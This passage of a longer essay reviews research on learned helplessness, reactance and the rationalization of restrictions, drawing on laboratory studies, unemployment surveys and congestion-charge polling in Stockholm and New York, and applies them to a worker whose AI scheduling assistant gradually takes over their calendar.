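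The usual helplessness pattern appeared only when one in five new keys won. Students who had always had control kept trying new keys on about 70% of turns. Among those who had lacked control, the rate fell to about 40% and stayed well below the other group's after they regained it. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of how much their choices had affected the results. Teodorescu and Erev concluded that people stop exploring because exploring is rarely rewarded, rather than because they feel they lack control.

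Hew and Bramley's *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) suggests the opposite. In their online game, 93 people tried to keep one slider inside a target zone by moving two others. Players lost a point for each move and earned five for each time step in the zone. In the training rounds, some players had sliders with weak, erratic effects, on top of a lot of random movement. In the test rounds, everyone had good control. Hew and Bramley also varied how often players were rewarded by giving some a target zone twice as wide as others'.

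Players who had trained with poor control made about 4.6 fewer moves on average in the test rounds. Those who also had the narrow zone scored no better than someone who never touched the sliders. The width of the zone, however, had no detectable effect on how often players moved.

This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because the players with poor control also got far fewer rewards for acting, which is what Teodorescu and Erev would blame. In Hew and Bramley's classification of every training move, about 22% of moves with good control led to or coincided with a reward, compared with about 8% of moves with poor control. Zone width made a smaller difference (about 18% for the wide zone and 12% for the narrow one), and Hew and Bramley call it an imprecise way to vary reward. Both experiments suggest that people try less after a period in which trying rarely brought a reward, but neither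 shows that a lack of control would have the same effect if the rewards for acting stayed the same.

### Where the passivity fails to spread

In people, passivity often doesn't carry over from one task to the next. In *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, feedback unrelated to performance left people more anxious, depressed and hostile, but they did as well as everyone else on the next task. A study that had only asked about their mood would have wrongly suggested that they had become passive. Song and Vilares mention other studies in which the effect appeared on some tests but not others.

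The type of bad event may matter as well. According to the original theory, an uncontrollable noise should make people passive however loud it is. *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, a doctoral thesis from Adelaide, presents evidence against this. A short run of failure can also make people try harder at first. Wortman and Brehm took this into account in 1975 when they combined the theories of helplessness and reactance.

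Some of what looks like helplessness in the laboratory may be resignation. Wang and Delgado (2021), in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, had 22 people choose between two buttons whenever an unpleasant tone was due. They could press one to try to avoid the tone, which lasted four seconds if they failed, or the other to give up and accept a two-second tone. At first, avoidance never worked, and people increasingly gave up. Later, without any announcement, it began to work about half the time, and they went back to trying.

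While avoidance never worked, giving up made sense because it halved the noise. It is more surprising that people started trying again, because a 50% chance of a four-second tone meant two seconds of noise on average, the same as if they gave up. They may have liked having some control for its own sake, or hoped to improve with practice, since the instructions said avoidance depended on timing. Either way, they differed from the yoked dogs, most of which never found out that they could escape.

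Abramson and colleagues suggest a reason that passivity in the laboratory may not continue after people leave. After an experiment, researchers normally explain that the problems had no solution. Participants can then blame their failure on psychologists who set impossible tasks, which is a very specific cause. Someone who has spent years sending complaints to an unresponsive employer gets no such explanation.

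### When things go well without you

A worker whose scheduling assistant does a good job has lost control without suffering for it. The original theory should still apply, because it defines control only in terms of probabilities, so good outcomes can be as uncontrollable as bad ones. Baratta and colleagues recall that the theory's founders expected "inescapable food" to interfere with an animal's later attempts to learn how to get food.

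The evidence is mixed on whether good outcomes people can't control make them helpless. Abramson and colleagues cite several studies in which unearned good outcomes impaired later learning in animals or people. In one, hungry animals that had received food whatever they did were then worse at learning to escape shock. Lamb (1982), in *The Use of Verbal and Concrete Positive Reinforcement to Induce Learned Helplessness*, also wrote that the few studies of unearned rewards up to then had found helplessness. But Benson and Kennelly (1975), in *Learned Helplessness*, found that people did not become helpless when told they were right every time they attempted an unsolvable problem, although uncontrollable bad events did cause helplessness.

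One possible reason is that people who keep succeeding don't realise they lack control. Abramson and colleagues cite a finding that people notice this less easily when they are winning than when they are losing. Hew and Bramley's players felt more in control when the target zone was wide, even though the sliders worked no better. Abramson and colleagues also thought that unearned good outcomes probably don't make people sad, even if they impair learning.

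The 2016 reversal makes it even less likely that good outcomes cause helplessness, because it treats passivity as a response to prolonged bad events. But Baratta and colleagues speculate that a person who experiences only good events may never build up resistance to adversity. Similarly, activating the prefrontal region in rats that were not receiving shocks did not protect them against later shocks.

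Suppose an AI assistant gets a good result 95% of the time unaided and 96% of the time with the user's input. The user's contingency is then 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01. The user nearly always gets a good result but has almost no influence on it. With a worse assistant that succeeded 60% of the time alone and 90% with help, the user's contingency would be 0.30. Nobody has restricted the user of the better assistant, who has less control only because the assistant needs less help.

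The user would also struggle to notice the remaining 0.01. To detect it reliably, they would have to compare more than 6,000 tasks done with their input to as many done without it. The difference could still matter, because it means four failures in a hundred instead of five, and some failures are serious.

A user who stops checking this assistant's work is delegating, not showing helplessness, because nothing bad has happened to them and the time they save may be worth more than the extra 1% of good results. Helplessness would be a possible explanation if the assistant's success rate when working alone fell to 60% and the user still did nothing, although their input could raise it to 90%. Even then, the user might not have noticed the change, because they stopped checking when checking made almost no difference.

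## Why can the same loss bring resistance first and passivity later?

Reactance theory predicts that people who lose control will try harder, while the original theory of learned helplessness predicts that they will try less. In 1975, Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm argued that both predictions are right, but at different points in the same process.

In their model, the response to losing control depends on how much control a person expects to have. Someone who expects control and doesn't get it feels reactance and tries harder. If the extra effort fails too, the person expects a little less control next time. After enough failures, the person expects no control and sees no reason to try. The more the outcome matters to people, the harder they should fight at first and the more passive they should become in the end. Someone who never expected control should become passive without resisting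 first.

The worker who came in on Monday to find the edit button greyed out has always run the calendar and assumes that asking the manager will fix the problem. The manager refuses, so the worker gets angry, writes a longer complaint and asks colleagues to sign it. The central office rejects it. The worker makes two more appeals during the spring, each shorter than the last, and by June just attends whatever meetings appear. In September the office begins to grant requests for changes, but the worker doesn't send one.

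Until September, this could have been resignation, because the appeals really were failing. Wortman and Brehm thought giving up might be the best response to something one can't control, since fighting on may be more stressful. They suggested that therapy should give people practice with both controllable and uncontrollable outcomes and teach them to tell the difference.

A colleague who never cared much about scheduling might send one irritated email in the first week and then forget about it. A temp who joined in April, when the central office already ran every calendar, probably wouldn't send one.

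As failures accumulate, effort should rise above its normal level and then fall below it. When the outcome is important, the peak should be higher and the low point lower. Because effort passes through its normal level on the way down, someone who has lost control should at some point try as hard as someone who has lost nothing. A researcher who measured effort only at that point would find no effect, so a proper test has to compare different amounts of failure.

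### One failure or several

Roth and Kubal made such a comparison in *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance* (1975). They gave 63 undergraduates problems like Hiroto and Seligman's pattern puzzles, with feedback unrelated to their answers. Some students got one problem and others got three. They also made the task seem more important to some students than to others.

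Failure improved later performance in some conditions and harmed it in others. More failure and greater importance each made helplessness more likely, which fits the falling part of the curve. It is less clear whether importance also strengthened the early resistance. *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, the Adelaide thesis, reviews dozens of these experiments and gives two conflicting accounts of the effect of importance after a single problem.

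Roth and Kubal had made the task seem important by linking it to intelligence, but the psychologist Mario Mikulincer pointed out that this may also have led students to blame themselves for failing. In a later experiment, he instead told some students that the results would help reform the education system and others that the results didn't matter. After four unsolvable problems, the students who thought the task was important did worst on a reasoning test. Those who thought it was unimportant did no worse than students who had received solvable problems.

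Mikulincer had already studied self-blame directly in *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems* (1988). He divided undergraduates by whether they usually blamed bad events on themselves or on outside causes, then gave them zero, one, or four unsolvable problems. After one problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than the others and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse.

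The model can explain this reversal. People who think they caused a failure may also think they can put it right, so they expect more control and try harder. By the fourth failure, the same habit of self-blame may lead them to think they aren't good enough. But Mikulincer did not assign people to a way of explaining failure, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

The Adelaide thesis cites several other studies in which people did better after one unsolvable problem and worse after several. What people are told about the problems can also matter. When Tennen and Eller repeated Roth and Kubal's experiment in 1977, they told some students that the three unsolvable problems were getting progressively harder. These students did not become helpless, and if anything did slightly better than the comparison groups.

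Barber found no such curve in a 1989 experiment. He gave six groups different numbers of attempts, from 5 to 30, to stop a quiet tone, and compared people who could stop it with people who could not. Lack of control impaired later performance after 10 attempts and after 30, but not in the other four conditions. Barber suggested that people give up when they run out of simple solutions, recover when they think of more complicated ones, and give up again when those fail. With six conditions, some of this variation could also be due to chance.

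### Is solving puzzles a form of resistance?

The effects in these experiments are often small. Critics of Hiroto and Seligman's study, one of the best known, pointed to average response times of 8 seconds in one group and 7.3 in another. That 0.7-second difference is a much weaker effect than a dog lying down and accepting electric shocks.

Treating good performance as resistance is also odd, because a student who works hard on a psychologist's anagrams is doing what the psychologist asked. A defiant student might refuse to do them or do them badly on purpose. Wortman and Brehm recognised this and suggested that some poor performance after failure could be hostility rather than helplessness. This is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test with anagrams, because both good and bad scores can then count as reactance.

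In 1981, Snyder and colleagues tried to detect such hostility by giving students unsolvable problems and then playing music during the next task. They told some of the students that the music would help. If the students had wanted to spite the experimenter, those told this should have done worse, but they did better.

An earlier experiment, by Roth and Bootzin in 1974, measured attempts to regain control more directly. While students worked on problems on a screen, the picture sometimes blurred, and the researchers recorded whether the students stood up or approached the experimenter about it. Students who had failed at unsolvable problems did this more often and sooner than the others, and those who had failed at two did it more than those who had failed at one. Yet their scores on the problems were no better than other students', and if anything slightly worse, so the scores alone would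 not have revealed their resistance.

Some later evidence also supports the idea that losing control makes people more active at first. In a series of experiments, Greenaway, Storrs and colleagues (2014) found that loss of control can increase approach motivation, the drive to go after what one wants.

The later passivity may have other causes, such as a wish to protect one's self-esteem. Someone who has failed several times can avoid looking stupid by not trying, because failure without effort is weak evidence of low ability. Frankel and Snyder tested this in 1978 by describing the same anagrams as either moderately or extremely difficult. If people give up because they expect to fail, they should do worse when told the anagrams are extremely difficult. But students who had first worked on unsolvable problems did badly only when told the anagrams were moderately difficult. Apparently, they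 felt safe trying the "extremely difficult" ones because they could blame failure on the difficulty. A 1989 replication with schoolgirls did not find this pattern.

Williams and Teasdale (1982), in *Facilitation and helplessness*, proposed a different explanation, in which effort after failure depends on how difficult and important the task seems and on the drawbacks of trying. If people weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, an important goal should keep them trying for longer, whereas in Wortman and Brehm's model it should eventually make them more passive. In Williams and Teasdale's experiment, when the task seemed hard, people who thought it important did better than people who thought it unimportant. Mikulincer's experiment on education reform found the reverse after repeated failure. Perhaps importance keeps people trying while success still looks possible and makes them give up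 more completely once it doesn't, but neither experiment followed people for long enough to show this.

Wortman herself co-wrote a broader critique, *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes* (Silver, Wortman and Klos, 1982). She and her colleagues accepted that uncontrollable events reliably impair performance on later tasks. But they argued that this may happen for reasons other than an expectation of having no control, and that participants may not admit what they think of the experiment. They also thought artificial laboratory tasks were too narrow for such a complex subject, and urged researchers to study uncontrollable events in people's lives.

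The problem is especially serious for research on resistance, because a student with an unsolvable puzzle has no manager to appeal to, no colleagues to recruit and no history of being in charge. The loss also lasts less than an afternoon. The criticism still applies to current methods. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* describes unsolvable anagrams as a way to produce something like helplessness, but acknowledges that participants may only become stressed.

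### Losing a job

Unemployment is a more realistic test because people lose something important and may not get it back for months. In *Unemployment stress* (1986), Baum, Fleming and Reddy compared employed people with people who had been out of work for different lengths of time. The unemployed had higher levels of stress hormones in their urine and did worse on behavioural tasks. Their behaviour and explanations for events suggested reactance soon after the job loss and helplessness later, as Wortman and Brehm had predicted.

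However, the early and late groups were made up of different people. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs, half of them persistent and half passive, and nobody's character changes. If 60% of the persistent people and 20% of the passive people find work every three months, the group still unemployed changes as follows.

| Time since job loss | Persistent | Passive | Share who are persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
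| 0 months | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 months | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 6 months | 8 | 32 | 20% |

Comparing the newly unemployed with people who had been out of work for six months would make it look as if people had given up over time, even though none of them had.

The figures are invented, but there is evidence for this kind of sorting. Infurna and colleagues (2016) used repeated interviews with the same people in a German survey. People who felt less in control of their lives before losing their jobs were more likely to remain unemployed over the following year, as were people whose sense of control fell more steeply around the time of the job loss. The second finding fits Wortman and Brehm's model better than the first, but those people may have felt less control because they correctly saw that their prospects were poor.

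A larger study found passivity without the early resistance. Soral, Bukowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged unemployment is associated with control loss*, surveyed 748 unemployed and 307 working people. The long-term unemployed were more apathetic than people in work and made fewer efforts to regain control. The study found virtually no support for the idea that people respond to losing control by trying to regain it.

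This doesn't rule out an early burst of resistance. In *Long-term unemployment leads to disengagement and apathy* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), the most recently unemployed group had been out of work for zero to three months. If people fight hard for two weeks and then tire, the group's average might not show it. The survey also questioned different people at each stage, so it has the same sorting problem as the 1986 study.

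In the Polish survey, the long-term unemployed were more inclined to blame governments or corporations for their situation, but less likely to join protests or other collective action. They still minded, even though they did less about it. Whether this was helplessness or resignation depends on whether more effort would have got them jobs, which the survey can't show.

### When the expectation goes first

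In most of the laboratory studies, the experimenter implies that the problem has a solution, so participants start out expecting some control and lose that expectation by trying and failing. But people could also come to expect less control without trying to regain it.

The worker whose scheduling assistant took over gradually may be an example. This worker has not appealed or been refused, but may still have stopped thinking of the calendar as theirs to run. If the company then removes the off switch, the worker may respond like the temp who joined in April. On Wortman and Brehm's model, the worker would not resist, having already lost the expectation of control that drives resistance.

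None of the studies above tests this. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told people from the start that they had no control, and the results are mixed. Harris and Tryon found in 1983 that an unsolvable task harmed later performance only if people had believed they could solve it. In a 1972 study by Thornton and Jacobs, people who knew they could not avoid electric shocks improved on a later mental test. But in a 1981 study by Lubow and colleagues, people who were only asked to sit through loud tones did as badly afterwards as people who had tried in vain to stop them.

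If Harris and Tryon are right, someone who never resists may never become helpless either. The worker with the assistant might do nothing about the calendar but still fight for a pay rise or a better desk. But some experiments have found effects like helplessness after rewards that came regardless of what the animal or person did, so even an assistant that does its job well might make the worker more passive elsewhere.

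The worker might also resist late. A person can stop thinking of a decision as theirs to make and still assume they could take it back. If the worker tries the off switch after a bad week and it no longer works, reactance becomes possible again because the worker still expected to have that control. By then, the worker may have fewer ways to act on it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would let people run a task, then take it over suddenly for one group and in small, welcome steps for another, asking both groups throughout how much control they expected to have. They would then refuse everyone's next request to take the task back, count how often people tried again, and finally offer a working way to regain control. If the gradual group expected less control before the refusal and tried less often after it, that would support the prediction. If its members then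 used the working option as readily as the other group, they had not become helpless.

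## Why do people come to approve of restrictions they cannot undo?

Two workers who lost the edit button may both stop complaining, but for different reasons. One may have given up appealing while still wanting the button back. The other may no longer have a grievance, having decided after a month or two that the central office schedules meetings quite well.

The psychologist Kristin Laurin thinks that people's chance of overcoming a restriction determines whether they want the forbidden thing more or stop wanting it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With, But Rebel When They Think There's An Out*, she argues that people are better off giving up if nobody can do anything about the restriction. If they have a chance of overcoming it, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate them to fight.

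### Speed limits and phones

Laurin and colleagues tested this in 2012 with two online experiments. In the first, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

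Students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did, and those who thought it was only likely viewed it less favourably. The standardised coefficients, where zero means no difference from the control group, were 0.26 (p = .04) and −0.18 (p = .06). The first result is just inside psychology's usual threshold for statistical significance (p below .05), and the second is just outside it.

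Both effects came from students who often drove in the city, with coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40 (p = .02 for each). Students who seldom drove showed no reliable change in either direction, presumably because they had little to protect or get used to.

But the students may simply have inferred that a law certain to pass had fewer known faults than one still facing a vote. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 US residents about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. In each group, some read of no ban, some of a certain ban, and some of a ban that officials had either a "quite small" or a "reasonable" chance of voting down. If people were only inferring a ban's merits from its chance of passing, that chance should have affected their views in the same way for both countries.

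People who read that a ban was certain in their own country cared less about using a phone while driving than people who read the same about India (p < .001). When the ban was uncertain, they cared more than the India group (p = .005 and p = .004), and a quite small chance of defeat had about the same effect as a reasonable one. When no ban was expected, the country made no difference. The interaction between country and type of ban accounts for about 9% of the variation in attitudes that other factors don't explain, calculated from the published figures. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Americans may trust their own government more than India's to know what American roads need.

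The evidence was weaker in comparisons with the American control group, with p = .02 for the certain ban, .04 for the very likely one and .001 for the less likely one. These values may be too low. The paper reports three degrees of freedom for comparisons between two groups, which should have one. If the test statistics are right, the correct p-values are about .06, .10 and .02. The comparisons with India would still be significant after the same correction.

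Each group had only about 25 people in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and there appears to be no published direct replication of either. The restrictions were also mild and sensible, and had not yet taken effect. Laurin and colleagues accept that some absolute restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, such as a government decree that all marriages will be arranged from now on. Both experiments varied only how certain the restriction was, not how complete or permanent.

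### The day a rule takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies in which people's attitudes improved again when an expected change arrived. This suggests that people come to approve of a restriction partly because it has taken effect, and not only because they know it is definitely coming.

The first was a small exploratory survey about San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, 29 residents answered just before the ban and 50 the following week. The later group found the ban less inconvenient and less of an infringement of people's rights. But Laurin recruited both groups through Facebook advertisements, and people who click on a survey about a ban just before it starts may be angrier about it than those who click a week later.

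The second study involved 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They first reported how much of their smoking they did in these places. Laurin asked some of them again two days before the law took effect and the others two days after. Smokers who answered before the law took effect gave much the same figures as they had the first time. Those who answered afterward remembered doing less of their smoking there. Laurin thinks they were adjusting their memories to make the law less upsetting, although some may just have been reluctant to admit to something that had become illegal.

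In the third study, which Laurin preregistered, 621 Americans gave their views of Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after the inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the pattern also held for people who had preferred another candidate and for those who thought Trump performed poorly at the inauguration. It held whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion.

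Nobody doubted in mid-January that Trump would take office, so certainty can't easily explain the shift. Laurin argues that it happened because the presidency came to feel "psychologically real", an immediate part of people's lives. However, a presidency isn't a restriction, and the shift happened over days. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* points out that people often still intensely dislike the status quo.

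### Three explanations

People find it uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with their behaviour. According to cognitive dissonance theory, they reduce the discomfort by changing whichever is easier to change. Drivers who oppose a new speed limit but obey it every day cannot easily change their behaviour, so their opinion may change instead.

According to system-justification theory, which the psychologist John Jost helped develop, people want to believe that they live in a fair and sensible society, so they look for merits in its existing rules, including rules that disadvantage them. Laurin favours this explanation for the 2018 results.

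The social theorist Jon Elster described a third process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's terms, the fox has an adaptive preference, meaning one that has shifted unintentionally to fit what is available. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes, but it has not come to approve of their being out of reach. Elster distinguished this process from deliberately training oneself to want less.

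All three processes could operate at once, but they should affect different people. Only someone who wanted the lost thing can stop wanting it, so adaptive preferences fit the frequent drivers. They also fit the phone experiment, in which people who faced a ban that was certain said using a phone while driving mattered less to them. System justification fits the Trump study better, because people who disliked Trump hadn't lost an option of their own that they could stop wanting. But it doesn't explain why a law from the same government had no effect on students who seldom drove.

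Dissonance theory has trouble explaining why people come to approve of restrictions. In its usual form, the theory holds that people feel little dissonance when someone makes them act against their beliefs, because they have an excuse. A law provides a strong excuse, so the theory should predict little change of mind in a driver who has no choice. But Laurin and colleagues found that people warmed to a restriction precisely when they expected to have no choice.

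### The dissonance replication

The role of choice in dissonance is now in doubt. In a standard test, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own view and lead some of them to feel freer to refuse than others. Those who feel freer should change their attitudes more, because they cannot blame the researcher. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) reports an attempt to reproduce this effect in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People given more choice did not change their attitudes significantly more than people given less.

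Critics replied that the test had not really removed choice. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones noted that the "low choice" group had rated its freedom, on average, at the midpoint of the scale. If these people felt fairly free, they may have felt dissonance too. Other critics suggested that modern consent forms remind everyone that they can refuse. They also reanalyzed the data and found that, among people who had argued against their own view, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more.

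Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of choice in their low-choice groups, yet the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. The reanalysis was exploratory, and strong opinions could explain its result, since people who hold them may feel less free when arguing the other side and may also be less likely to change their views. Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed replication does not refute dissonance theory. But they also found that 104 earlier studies of this type had a median of 13.5 people per group, when detecting a typical effect in social psychology would take about 86. None of the earlier studies was preregistered.

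Laurin's 2012 experiments also had far fewer than 86 people per group, but they did not use the essay method, so its failure is not direct evidence against them. One result of the replication even supports them slightly. People who wrote against their own view, in both the high-choice and low-choice groups, ended up less opposed to the other side than people who wrote on a neutral topic. Perhaps people can come to accept something without feeling that they chose it, or perhaps the arguments they thought up for the essay persuaded them.

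### Road tolls in Stockholm and New York

Real restrictions last longer than laboratory ones, and road tolls are useful to study because pollsters ask about them repeatedly. In January 2006, Stockholm began a trial that charged drivers to cross a boundary around the inner city. The trial ended before a referendum that September, in which 53% voted for the charge, and the charge returned permanently in 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) collects six surveys on how people would vote. The figures exclude undecided respondents.

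| Survey | Situation | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge now permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | In its fourth year as a permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | In its fifth year as a permanent charge | 68% |

The details of this case fit reactance followed by rationalization less well than the overall pattern does. Before the trial, support fell most among people who did not expect to pay, and they had the least freedom to lose. Eliasson suggests that anti-car rhetoric and the mayor's broken promise not to introduce a toll put some of them off. The trial was also far from absolute, because it was temporary and voters knew they would decide its future. On the 2012 theory, it should have provoked reactance, yet support rose by 19 points. Laurin's later idea that the key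 factor is a rule taking effect fits this rise better than the idea that the key factor is certainty.

A simpler explanation is that the charge worked. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and congestion by 30–50%, so people may have discovered benefits they hadn't expected. *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation of a congestion charge* (Schuitema, Steg and Forward, 2010) found evidence for this in questionnaires given before and after the trial. Afterwards, people believed the charge had helped more with parking, congestion and pollution, and had cost them less, than they had expected.

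Eliasson tested the explanation over a longer period and found that it could explain only a small part of the change in support. The share of people who believed the charge affected congestion rose only slightly when the charge started. That share stayed level from 2006 to 2007, while support rose by another 12 points. By 2010 and 2011, the share had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, but support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%.

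These findings rule out the possibility that support rose only because people noticed less congestion, but they don't fully rule out relief that the charge was less bad than expected. Many people had feared crowded trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, none of which happened, and some drivers may have found paying less of a nuisance than they had imagined. Eliasson thinks this may have contributed, but doubts that it was enough to produce such a big and lasting rise in every group. Beliefs about benefits can also result from approval rather than cause it. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, the transport researcher Maria Börjesson describes a feedback loop in Gothenburg, where people who liked the charge believed more in its benefits, and vice versa.

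Eliasson favours the explanation that people came to see the charge differently. Before the trial, they argued about it as a moral question of cars, freedom and broken promises. After the referendum, the city's new centre-right leaders adopted it and agreed to spend the money on a road, and it became a dull piece of traffic management. The share of newspaper articles that were positive had also risen, from 3% before the trial to 42% during it. So by 2007 the charge was settled, but the public debate about it had also changed.

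New York's toll on driving into much of Manhattan, which began in January 2025, followed a similar path at first. Statewide support was 52% in January 2019, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019). A month before the toll began, it was 29%, according to Siena College Research Institute's *Hochul Job Approval & Favorability Ratings Up a Little, Remain Negative* (2024). Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) gives the figures for the first six months.

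| Statewide poll | For the toll | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 29% | 51% | 36% |
| March 2025 | 33% | 40% | 45% |
| May 2025 | 39% | 41% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 37% | 44% | 46% |

Opinion shifted more among voters in the city itself. In December, 32% supported the toll and 56% opposed it. Newsday reported that by March, 42% wanted to keep it and 35% did not. Among those who took a side, support rose from 36% to 55%, almost exactly the change in Stockholm between 2005 and 2006.

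The resemblance is partly due to a change in the pollsters' question. In December, they asked whether voters supported or opposed Governor Kathy Hochul's plan. In 2025, they asked whether the toll should "remain" or "be eliminated", gave Hochul's case for it and President Trump's case against it, and recorded people who were in the middle. Naming Trump as the toll's opponent probably made the toll more attractive to Democrats, who had narrowly opposed the plan in December (42% to 40%) but favoured keeping the toll by 51% to 30% in June. The three 2025 polls are comparable and show a small rise and then a small fall, both within the margin of error.

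In the suburbs near the city, 60% opposed the plan in December and 58% wanted the toll gone in June. Laurin's 2012 theory could explain this, because the federal government was trying to end the toll and suburban drivers had reason to hope it would succeed. But Stockholm's drivers also had reason to hope their toll would end in 2006, and they still came to approve of it. The benefits may also have been harder to see in New York. According to slides published by the Transportation Research Board, 8–14% fewer vehicles were entering the zone after a year, and traffic inside it was moving only 1% faster than in 2024.

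### Does a slow change look final?

Each feature of the scheduling assistant has an off switch, so no single feature is an absolute restriction. In the phone experiment, even a small chance that the ban would fail provoked reactance. But a worker can regard every feature as optional and still think the overall trend is settled, perhaps because they assume that AI will eventually run everyone's calendar. Eliasson cites research by Jens Schade and Markus Baum in which people viewed road pricing more favourably if they believed it was inevitable. A worker who thinks about the trend may therefore come to approve of it, while one who thinks about next month's feature may resent that feature. Laurin and colleagues suspected that whether people believe a restriction is absolute matters more than whether it actually is, but their experiments did not test this.

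Many workers might do neither. Students who seldom drove barely reacted to the speed limit, whether or not it was certain, and an assistant that takes over one minor decision at a time may never matter enough at any step to produce a response. A slow change also has no single day on which it takes effect. If people rationalize a new rule when it takes effect, eighteen months of small updates might bring eighteen small shifts in attitude, or none.

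The worker may also forget how things used to be. Stockholm car owners' answers in 2006 implied they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5–10%, but private traffic had fallen by about 30%. They misremembered their opinions too. In the 2006 survey, 29% of people said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in 2007 only 13% said so. Eliasson points out that 20–25% of the workforce start or change jobs each year and 15–20% of people move house, so fewer and fewer people have a routine from before the charge to compare with.

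A worker who has forgotten how much of their calendar they used to control may sincerely say that they like the assistant and that little has changed. This answer would look like rationalization in a survey, but it would not be, because the worker would not know they had lost anything.

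## Does a gradual loss provoke less resistance than a sudden one?

A worker who has forgotten ever running the calendar has no reason to fight for it. But forgetting takes time, and the assistant's new features may arrive faster than the worker gets used to them. Reactance theory alone doesn't settle how the worker will respond in that case. Reactance depends on how large the threat seems, so a feature that books one type of meeting should provoke less of it than an office that takes over the whole calendar. However, a threat that implies further threats should provoke more, and after five new features the worker may expect a sixth to take over more of the calendar.

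### Losing sixty points of freedom

An example with invented numbers can help show when each prediction holds. Suppose an employer wants to take away sixty points of a worker's freedom to set their own schedule, either all at once or in twelve monthly steps of five points. The worker resists whenever their freedom falls more than ten points below what they expect.

If all sixty points go at once, the gap is sixty and the worker resists. If they go in steps, the result depends on how quickly the worker's expectations fall. Say that between one step and the next, expectations close a fraction *a* of the gap. The next step then adds five points:

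gap after the next step = (1 − a) × current gap + 5

The gap grows towards 5/a and levels off there, because at that size the worker gets used to five points a month, the same number they lose.

| Step | Gap if expectations never adjust (a = 0) | Gap if a = 0.25 | Gap if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 11.56 | 8.75 |
| 6 | 30 | 16.44 | 9.84 |
| 12 | 60 | 19.37 | just under 10 |

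A worker who gets used to half the gap each month never resists, despite losing all sixty points by the end of the year. A worker who gets used to only a quarter of the gap each month, or who never adjusts, starts resisting at the third step.

The formula 5/a doesn't include the total loss, so the faster-adjusting worker would put up with losing six hundred points in this way as quietly as sixty. Resistance depends on the size of each step compared with how far expectations fall before the next one. The employer could therefore avoid resistance from the slower-adjusting worker by waiting three months between steps instead of one. In that time, the worker's expectations would close about 58% of the gap (1 − 0.75³), so the gap would level off at about 8.6 points.

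People also get used to sudden losses. If the slower-adjusting worker loses 60 points at once, the gap shrinks to 45 after a month and about 34 after two, and falls below 10 in the eighth month. If the same worker loses the points in monthly steps, the gap stays above 10 from the third month to the fourteenth. A gradual loss can therefore provoke longer resistance than a sudden one, although the resistance may be milder because the gap never reaches 20.

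The example so far counts only past losses. Suppose the faster-adjusting worker notices a pattern after the second step, when the gap is 7.5 points, and starts to count future losses too, weighted by their probability. The worker still has 50 points left to lose, so even a 6% chance of losing them adds three points and raises the gap above ten. A visible series of losses can therefore provoke resistance even when the individual steps would not. But a worker who feels sure of losing the rest may lower their expectations in advance, which would make resistance less likely.

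### The nearest direct tests

Few experiments appear to have compared people who lost a freedom all at once with people who lost the same freedom in steps. The closest ones test parts of the question.

Archer (1976), in *Reactance as a result of repeated threats and an intervening restoration*, compared one threat to freedom with two. Participants read about a fictional candidate for a public post, then read two messages in his favour. The first message always threatened their freedom to reject him, and for some participants the second did too. Between the messages, some participants had to write an essay against the candidate, which gave them a chance to reassert that freedom.

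Archer expected a second threat to turn people further against the candidate unless they had written the essay. One possible reason was that a second threat from the same person would make it clearer that the pressure was deliberate. But the second threat made a significant difference only when it came from a different person and people had not written the essay. Archer suggested that people treat two threats from one source as a single long threat, but treat threats from two sources as separate.

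If that is right, a worker may experience a year of updates to one scheduling assistant as a single continuing nuisance, but might be angrier if the calendar, the expenses system and the holiday planner each took over a decision in the same month. However, Archer proposed this explanation after seeing the results, which did not fit either of the explanations the experiment was designed to test.

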